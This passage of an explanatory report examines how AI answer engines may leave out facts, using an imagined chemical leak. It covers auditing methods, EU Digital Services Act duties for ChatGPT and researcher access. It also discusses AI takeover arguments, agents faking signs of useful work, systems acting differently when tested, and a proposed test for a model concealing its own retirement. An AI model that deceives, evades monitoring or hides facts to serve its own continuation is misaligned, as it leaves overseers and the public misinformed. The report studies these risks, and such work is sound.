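Engines may also share a search index, which you can't tell from their brand names. OpenAI, for example, sends ChatGPT's queries to an outside search provider. Competition policy could make engines' searches more alike. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) describes a July decision by the European Commission, the EU's executive, requiring Google to share anonymised data on queries, clicks, views and rankings with rivals, including AI services that search the web. Google has appealed. The data might help a small engine find the Arden Falls newspaper, but if every rival learned from Google's rankings, they might all rank the same small sites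 low.

To catch a shared omission, an auditor could draw the fact list from the fire service's call log or the local radio bulletin.

### Gaps that a bigger comparison leaves open

An auditor could cover towns that nobody thought to list by drawing incidents at random from an official register of chemical spills and asking each engine about the water in the nearest town. The audit would then miss only spills that are absent from the register or added too late.

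An audit can also miss an omission because of timing. If the engines omit the leak for two days, an audit that runs once a week at a random time has a 29% chance (2/7) of running during those days. A daily audit would always catch the omission, provided its questions already covered the town.

Test accounts without history also can't show an omission that depends on a user's history. If ChatGPT leaves out the leak only for people who have said they like short answers, a hundred fresh accounts will all get answers that mention it. Tests through a developer interface can miss filters that a company adds to its app, and they can record omissions that don't occur in the app, for example because the interface searches the web less often. A system may also behave differently when its input looks like a test.

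### What the company's own records would add

A log of the pages an engine retrieved and discarded could show whether an omission came from a deliberate rule or a gap in the search index, which repeating the question can't do. The table applies the made-up rates from earlier (0.8, 0.7 and 0.6) to 1,000 answers to show how many times the leak gets through each step.

| What happens to the leak | In the retrieved pages | In the chosen passages | In the answer |
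|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 800 | 560 | 336 |
| The index lacks all three reports | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A rule discards the reports after retrieval | 800 | 0 | 0 |
| Training or an instruction keeps the leak out of the text | 800 | 560 | 0 |

The last three cases look identical from outside. The log should come from the software that runs the search, because a model's own account of which pages it used could be wrong. It should also record why the system discarded a page, since either a spam filter or a rule about the plant could remove three honest reports.

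The log wouldn't show whether the omission came from an instruction or from training. To find out, the auditor needs the operator's standing instructions that were in force that night. If they contain a rule to ignore reports about the plant, as Grok's once did for sources about Musk and Trump, the auditor has direct evidence that somebody chose to exclude those reports. If they don't, training remains a possible cause, and it may be impossible to say whether anyone intended the result.

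Instructions, models and search providers all change, so an auditor also needs a version history with the date of each change and the share of users who got it. This would help with omissions that last only a day or two, and with telling apart changes made close together, such as Google's ranking update on 10 November and its new model for AI Mode two days later. Without it, experiments on small groups of users are hard to find. If a company tries a new filter on 2% of users, a random sample of 100 users would miss them all 13% of the time (0.98¹⁰⁰).

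A sample of real questions, with the answers people received, would reveal the most of what comparison misses. The answers would reflect people's saved preferences and the consumer product's filters, and there would be no test for the system to detect. The sample could also point to a topic nobody had listed. For example, a sudden rise in questions about dead fish near Arden Falls would suggest that something had happened there, even if no engine had retrieved a page about it.

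If a rule affected one answer in 1,000, an auditor would need a random sample of about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer, and would then have to recognise it. For most purposes, it would be better to sample from one region, subject or week.

### The EU's new rules for ChatGPT

So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves how much of this to show outsiders. In the EU, that is about to change for ChatGPT, which the Commission designated a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to society, pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access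 to data.

Accounts of the deadline differ slightly. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", while PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026. The announcement doesn't state when the Commission notified OpenAI. If that was also 31 August, the four months end on 31 December 2026 and the duties apply from the start of January, which fits both accounts.

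It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) takes the designation to cover the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to have separated its functions. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) considers the designation defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how the Commission applies it.

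The difference would matter in Arden Falls if the town were in the EU, because ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. On the narrowest reading, the rules might not cover an answer that omitted the leak because ChatGPT never searched for it.

### Does any duty reach an omission?

Article 34 of the act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, lists the risks a company must assess. They include harm to freedom of information, media pluralism, civic discourse, elections, public security and public health. Omission isn't listed, but an answer that leaves out a chemical leak could plausibly harm several of these.

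OpenAI would still have no duty to mention the leak, but it would have to consider whether ChatGPT's design creates a systemic risk of this kind, weigh how likely and severe that risk is, and take reasonable steps to reduce it. Repeatedly leaving out local emergencies across Europe might qualify as such a risk, though one bad answer in one town probably wouldn't. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the assessment should also cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites sources, because this affects how visible publishers are. But the publisher of an omitted story would still have no right to the kind of explanation the act gives people whose posts a platform demotes.

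Companies write their own assessments, and they can leave things out too. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of X's three published yearly reports assessed Grok. She argues that X should have included it because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

Experience with other subjects is also discouraging. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found little substantive change in the second round of reports on civic discourse and elections, including one on Google Search.

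The yearly audits also have gaps. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that many of this year's auditors declined to judge subjects that regulators were already investigating. Deloitte excluded seven areas from its audit of the shopping site Shein for this reason. If the Commission opened an investigation into ChatGPT's sources, OpenAI's auditor might decline to judge them until the investigation ended.

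The public will have to wait for OpenAI's first report. Under Article 42 in the Council of the EU's text, a company must give regulators its completed assessment without undue delay, but it can wait until three months after receiving the audit report to publish the assessment. The Commission made the first designations in April 2023, and the first assessments and audits came out in late 2024. On a similar timetable, OpenAI's would appear in early 2028. The company can also leave confidential material out of the published version, though it must give regulators the full one.

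### What researchers will be able to request

Regulators can ask a designated company for data and for an explanation of how it designs and tests its algorithms. Article 40 of the act, set out in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, also lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks. To be approved, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The Arden Falls newspaper wouldn't qualify, but a university could investigate based on the newspaper's reporting.

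Other researchers who are independent of commercial interests, including those at non-profits, have a right to publicly accessible data in the service's interface. This right is useful for studying social media, but it may be much less useful for studying ChatGPT, because most answers appear only to the person who asked.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that approved researchers can request, including the content individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, results of experiments on new features, and records of changes to moderation systems. These come close to two of the records an auditor would want, the version history and the sample of real answers. The regulation doesn't mention logs of discarded pages or a chatbot's standing instructions, but it says its examples are current and may evolve, so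 researchers could still request them.

Researchers can't get a log that the company never kept. Article 40 lets a company ask to change a request when it doesn't have the data, and nothing in the article requires the company to record every page its engine discards. To investigate the leak months later, researchers would need a separate rule requiring operators to keep such logs for a set period. Storing every page behind every answer would be expensive, but a sample might be enough.

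The process is also slow compared with a chemical leak. PPC Land reports that six of the eight applications Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025 were withdrawn, though this count is early because the detailed rules came out only that October. Some projects have obtained access, including one that Vermeulen and Lemoine describe, by AlgorithmWatch, on whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. A study of lost clicks may not reveal missing facts, but researchers could use the same procedure for a study that looked for them.

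### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A few outsiders have deeper access than Article 40 is likely to give anyone. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR and three other groups, each with an agreed scope.

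Neither the work METR has published so far nor the outside tests of GPT-5 that OpenAI describes set out to measure which facts AI companies' products leave out of ordinary answers. METR (2026) describes an earlier exercise that tested how well Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. The GPT-5 tests dealt with subjects such as deception, biology and hacking.

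METR's access would suit that task well, because an evaluator could look through a model's raw reasoning for decisions to leave something out. The four companies let METR see that reasoning for the risk report, whereas ordinary users of some models see only a summary. The companies would have to agree to widen the scope, and METR's staff specialize in AI risk, so they would probably need help from people who know the news.

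### Trade secrets, privacy and pressure from governments

Operators have a good reason not to publish their logs and filter rules, because companies that plant pages to get into AI answers would learn which ones get through. That is a reason to make access confidential, which the EU rules already allow. If a request would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken security, OpenAI has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend it and must suggest another way to provide suitable data. Under the delegated regulation, commercial interests can justify changing the means of access, for example by adding security conditions, but they are not an automatic reason to refuse.

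An evaluator can withhold information while disclosing that it has done so. METR's risk report, for example, includes a statement that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. An auditor of answers could make a similar statement about the logs.

Privacy is a harder problem, especially in a small town. A question that mentions tap water, a new baby and a street beside the plant could identify a family in Arden Falls even without a name. One common protection is to release only questions that many people asked. But if the minimum were 50 people and only 30 residents asked about their water on Wednesday, this rule would withhold the answers the auditor needed.

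The EU rules allow for secure systems in which researchers can analyse data without taking it away. They could count how many of the 30 answers mentioned the leak and publish only that number. The company may run the system itself, which could let it see what the researchers are looking for. An auditor who suspects the company should therefore ask for a system run by a third party.

The most serious objection is that governments could use the same access to control answers. China's internet regulator already audits chatbots to check that they block politically sensitive content. If researchers could use a log to find out how an operator had hidden the leak, a government could use the same log to check whether its order to hide the leak had worked.

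A well-meant rule could also cause omissions. In The Insider's *OpenAI способна настроить ChatGPT в соответствии с требованиями ЕС*, Christoph Schmon of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that the wrong adjustments to ChatGPT could harm users' freedom of expression and information. An operator worried about spreading panic or being fined up to 6% of its annual turnover might hold back reports of a leak until the authorities confirmed them. According to an EU report quoted by Tech Policy Press, removing too much content from social media can also harm civic discourse and access to information.

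These risks are a strong argument against letting a regulator decide which facts an answer must contain, but a weaker one against making operators keep records that independent researchers can inspect, particularly if the records must include requests from governments. If officials asked an operator to keep the Arden Falls leak out of its answers until Friday, researchers could find the request and the name of the office that made it in those records.

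## Could omissions in AI answers keep a crisis from being noticed?

The largest worry about omission goes well beyond one town's water. A spreading disease, a failing bank or an AI system slipping out of its developer's control might go unnoticed for a while because AI answers leave it out. As an argument, this has four premises:

1. Many people, including officials, learn about events from AI answers.
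2. A few models write most of those answers.
3. Those models, or the people who control them, want some development to go unnoticed.
4. Omission keeps enough people unaware for long enough to change what happens.

If all four are true, a crisis could grow while the people who might have stopped it know nothing about it.

### Who has argued for something close

No prominent author seems to defend exactly these premises. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human skills could overpower humanity if they coordinated against it, a goal he assumes for the sake of argument. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. By "defeat" he means that AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not that it would make people "less informed".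 Concealment is only a means to that end. For example, AI systems might fake the outward signs of useful work on a company's servers while they prepared something else.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on human work and thought. As AI replaces both, people lose influence over all three, even if no AI system seeks power. People might come to rely on AI for news and analysis, and politicians might ask it which laws to pass. The paper's reply to the objection that people would notice and stop this is "not necessarily", mainly because pressure in one area spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence policy and public opinion. That explains why people might fail to resist a change they can see, which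 is a different problem from never hearing about it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument about omission doesn't depend on that assumption, because answer engines can already leave out a story.

Other writers worry about people using AI to seize power. Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research group Forethought have described how a small group could do this with AI systems that are secretly loyal to it. Such a group would clearly benefit from AI answers that left out its preparations.

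### How answer engines handle breaking news

The first premise is partly true. According to Pew Research Center's *Google announces changes to search*, 63% of US adults at least sometimes get news through search engines, and 65% at least sometimes come across AI summaries in search results. Only 6% of those who had seen the summaries trusted them a lot. The premise is much weaker if it is about people who learn about events only from AI, because most people also have other sources of news.

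Until this year, Google mostly kept AI Overviews out of search results for breaking news. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026) cites March figures from the search-data company NewzDash showing that Overviews appeared for 5.38% of searches on breaking news and major headlines, compared with 60.51% of health searches. In the same week, Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026) described cases where an Overview had pushed down Top Stories, Google's box of links to news articles.

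In June, Google began putting Top Stories inside some Overviews. Search Engine Land's *Top Stories roll out in Google AI Overviews* reports that a spokesperson has since confirmed the feature is live for all US mobile users. Tobitt reports that in the 30 days to 28 July, 15.5% of trending-news results pages with a Top Stories box had it inside the Overview. For world news, the share was 31.8% in the US and 18.9% in the UK. These percentages can't be compared with the 5.38% from March because they exclude pages without a Top Stories box.

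This change may help with omission. If the Overview leaves out the leak at Arden Falls but the box above it has the headline "Dead fish found below chemical plant", the resident will probably see the headline. But Google may not treat a question about tap water as a search for news, in which case it would show no box. NewzDash's founder also expects publishers that opt out of Google's AI features to lose their place in the box, with no guarantee that Google will show a separate box lower down.

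Google also wants to supply summaries to news sites. Bloomberg's *Google Pitches AI News Summary Tool to Skittish Media Outlets* (2026) reports that in February Google showed outlets including the Washington Post and NPR a tool that summarises articles, and they responded coolly. If such tools spread, even people who go straight to a news site might read an AI summary first.

Chatbots have become good at answering questions about the day's news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models over two weeks in February on 2,100 multiple-choice questions drawn from BBC stories in six languages, usually within a day of a story's publication. Four models got more than 90% right. In a later one-day check without answer options, scores were 16 to 17 points lower on average.

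We can learn little about omission from these results, because each question asked about a specific event. A chatbot that can answer how many detainees a spokesman mentioned might still omit the story when asked "What's in the news today?" The BBC is also easy to find online, unlike a page run by two retired teachers in Arden Falls. When the models failed to find anything relevant, the question was often about a very local matter, such as an incident in a village.

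Answers about public facts can also stay out of date for weeks. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes a test by Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, which asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July. The answers were usually right but often incomplete. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. That error probably kept very few people in Britain from learning who the prime minister was.

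AI answers can also make people better informed. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots and search engines with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines. AI summaries above search results did worse.

### Several models, several sets of sources

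A few companies serve most users, but their products don't all use the same sources. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Claude relied on a Hindi news site for Hindi questions, and GPT-4o-mini relied on Al Jazeera for Arabic ones. If one company hid a story, its competitors' products would probably still report it, and someone comparing the answers could notice the omission.

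That protection fails if the engines all miss the same story. Suzgun and colleagues found that all four companies' models gave similar wrong answers to Hindi questions, which suggests a common weakness in how they search. A government could also order every engine in its territory to leave something out. If the models were hiding something to serve their own goals, models from rival companies would have to share those goals. Karnofsky answers a similar objection by saying that a balance of power between AI systems won't help people if the systems coordinate. But coordination is a further assumption, and the audits of AI answers offer no evidence for it.

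### An operator's aims and a model's own

Operators sometimes have reasons to hide things, as China's rules and the instruction to Grok show. They can also change how they treat a whole subject without telling anyone. Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews spread from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025, but not to France, Turkey or Cuba. In 2025, answers about Covid included references only 50% of the time, compared with 92% for other subjects. Nothing suggests that Google did this to hide anything, but in a new epidemic, missing references would make omissions harder for readers to find.

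There is much less evidence that a model leaves things out for reasons of its own. No published audit appears to show a deployed answer engine doing so. DeepSeek's model mentioned sensitive topics in its reasoning and left them out of its answers, but Chinese law gives its developer a reason to train it that way. In Anthropic's experiment, the programming agents steered analysts towards one option, but the researchers had given them a preference.

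Ordinary causes explain the measured cases at least as well as deliberate concealment does. Suzgun and colleagues classified 1,497 wrong answers and traced 71.5% of them to retrieval. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, the model had found nothing relevant, and in 32.7% it had found a source on the same topic with different details. One model gave a worldwide figure for Indian merchant sailors from English-language sources instead of the one in the BBC's Hindi article. Another mistake confused the number of men playing cricket with the total for men and women, and there is no obvious reason to conceal how many women play.

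A better test would look for omissions that helped the model but not its operator. Suppose a company announced that it would retire a model next month and wanted as many customers as possible to know. If the model repeatedly left out the retirement when asked about the company's plans, while rival models given the same pages included it, it would be more plausible that the model had its own motive. Researchers would still need to check for more ordinary causes, such as training that discourages models from talking about themselves. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

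*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that the third premise may not be necessary. If engines favor large sites over small newsrooms because they are easier to find, some crises will go unreported even though nobody wants to hide them. The effect on residents would be the same, but accidental omissions won't be concentrated among the most important stories.

### Which events would be easy to hide

Omissions are hardest to notice when the question is open. If the resident asks about the leak by name, the engine can only report it, deny it, refuse to answer or leave a visible gap.

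In January, hours after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired magazine asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT answered correctly two days later, after searching the web, and concludes that the fault lay in how the system decides when to search. The denial was also easy to expose. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Perplexity made the same mistake, but Claude and Google did not.

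A denial can still do harm before anyone exposes it. Perplexity suggested that reports of Maduro's capture probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. A similar answer might lead a resident of Arden Falls to ignore a true rumour about the leak. She might also have heard the rumour slightly wrong. When Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in their questions, models that had scored 88% to 96% fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most easily misled model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time.

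A local disaster is hard to hide because people can also learn of it from neighbours, local radio or signs such as dead fish. A slow leak into groundwater that shows up only in a table of test results would be much easier to hide, and so would a gradual loss of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that fast economic growth could mask this loss, and they propose measuring it directly, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Publishing such a figure would also give people something to ask about by name.

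### How long an omission could last in Arden Falls

Suppose Arden Falls has 5,000 adults and 500 of them, or 10%, rely on AI assistants alone for news. That is a high estimate, since only 1% of people in the Reuters Institute's survey call a chatbot their main source. Suppose also that each of them asks an assistant one relevant question a day and has a 50% chance per day of hearing about the leak from someone else. If nobody interferes, the assistant's answer mentions the leak 34% of the time, as in the earlier example.

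The chance of hearing nothing on a given day is then 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33. After two days, 54 of the 500 people still don't know (0.33², or about 11%). If the operator suppresses the leak completely, only other people can tell them, and 125 still don't know (0.5², or 25%). Suppression therefore keeps another 71 people unaware, or 1.4% of the town's adults.

If h is the daily chance of hearing from other people and m the daily chance of hearing from the assistant, the average wait in days is

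1 / (1 − (1 − h)(1 − m)).

With complete suppression, m is zero and the wait is 1/h. The table adds two other cases with made-up figures.

| Case | Daily chance from other people | Daily chance from the assistant | Average wait | Average wait with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak, 10% rely on assistants alone | 50% | 34% | 1.5 days | 2 days |
| Leak, 90% rely on assistants alone | 5.6% | 34% | 2.7 days | 18 days |
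| Slow seepage into groundwater | 1% | 1% | 50 days | 100 days |

In the second case, a ninth as many people hear the news elsewhere, so the chance of meeting one of them falls from 50% to 5.6%. The 18-day estimate is too long because people who find out would tell others. Suppression still matters far more in a town where nearly everyone relies on assistants, because few neighbours would hear the news elsewhere and pass it on. The formula also assumes a new chance of finding out each day, but asking the same question again may not provide one.

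These objections make permanent concealment look very unlikely. The main reply is that an omission can do harm just by delaying recognition. A half-day delay could mean half a day of giving a baby contaminated water. If the cases in an outbreak double every four days, a response that starts eight days late faces four times as many cases. Karnofsky makes a similar point about AI takeover. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a civil war, where people can start fighting quite suddenly.

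However, delay matters most when it affects the people who would respond. A fire service that knows about the leak can close the water intake while 125 residents still haven't heard about it. But all 5,000 adults are at risk if the omission keeps the fire service from finding out.

### Analysts and officials who read AI briefings

For that reason, the greater risk may lie with the few analysts, journalists and officials who decide what to escalate. American agencies are giving AI more of this work. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "co-workers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). He also said that AI would not do the analysts' thinking for them (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The NSA, which intercepts communications, wants AI to help its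 analysts sift through huge stores of data (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). At the Pentagon, 1.5 million workers use the GenAI.mil system, and officials have boasted of using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026).

None of this shows how often an AI system decides which reports an official sees. AI may also help officials notice important items. An agency that collects more than its staff can read already misses things, so it is fairer to compare AI with overworked staff than with perfect readers.

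The best-documented failure so far was a false alarm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that a report written in the spring, during the war with Iran, had wrongly said a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot intercepted intelligence and details of the ship's cargo, then used AI again to write the report. Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials looked at the intelligence more closely and called off the operation.

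The opposite mistake would have been much harder to catch. Officials checked the report because they were about to act on it. If the ship had been carrying nuclear parts and the chatbot had called them farm machinery, officials would have had no reason to send aircraft or look again. Agencies are therefore likely to discover more of AI's false alarms than of its omissions. Some intelligence officials also told CNN that AI has increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, which leaves less time to check the underlying material.

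Readers of an AI briefing may have little to help them notice what it leaves out. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* describes a generated assessment with the usual sections and carefully worded confidence levels, but no sign that anything is missing. US intelligence standards require analysts to say which sources support which judgments. A reviewer can ask a human author about a source or a rejected explanation, but may have nobody to ask about a generated summary. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, cautions that AI-written assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

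The risk of missing a crisis is greater when everyone uses the same system, as it is when answer engines share a search index. If three analysts read the incoming reports separately and each has a 70% chance of spotting an early sign of an epidemic, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time, assuming their mistakes are independent. If they all rely on one AI briefing that includes the sign 70% of the time, all three will miss it at least 30% of the time.

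An agency could reduce the risk by having somebody read a random sample of what the AI left out. If the AI leaves 1,000 reports out of a briefing each day and ten of them matter, a daily sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten. Over five days of similar omissions, the chance rises to more than 90%. But if only one report matters, on a single day, the sample has a 5% chance of including it.
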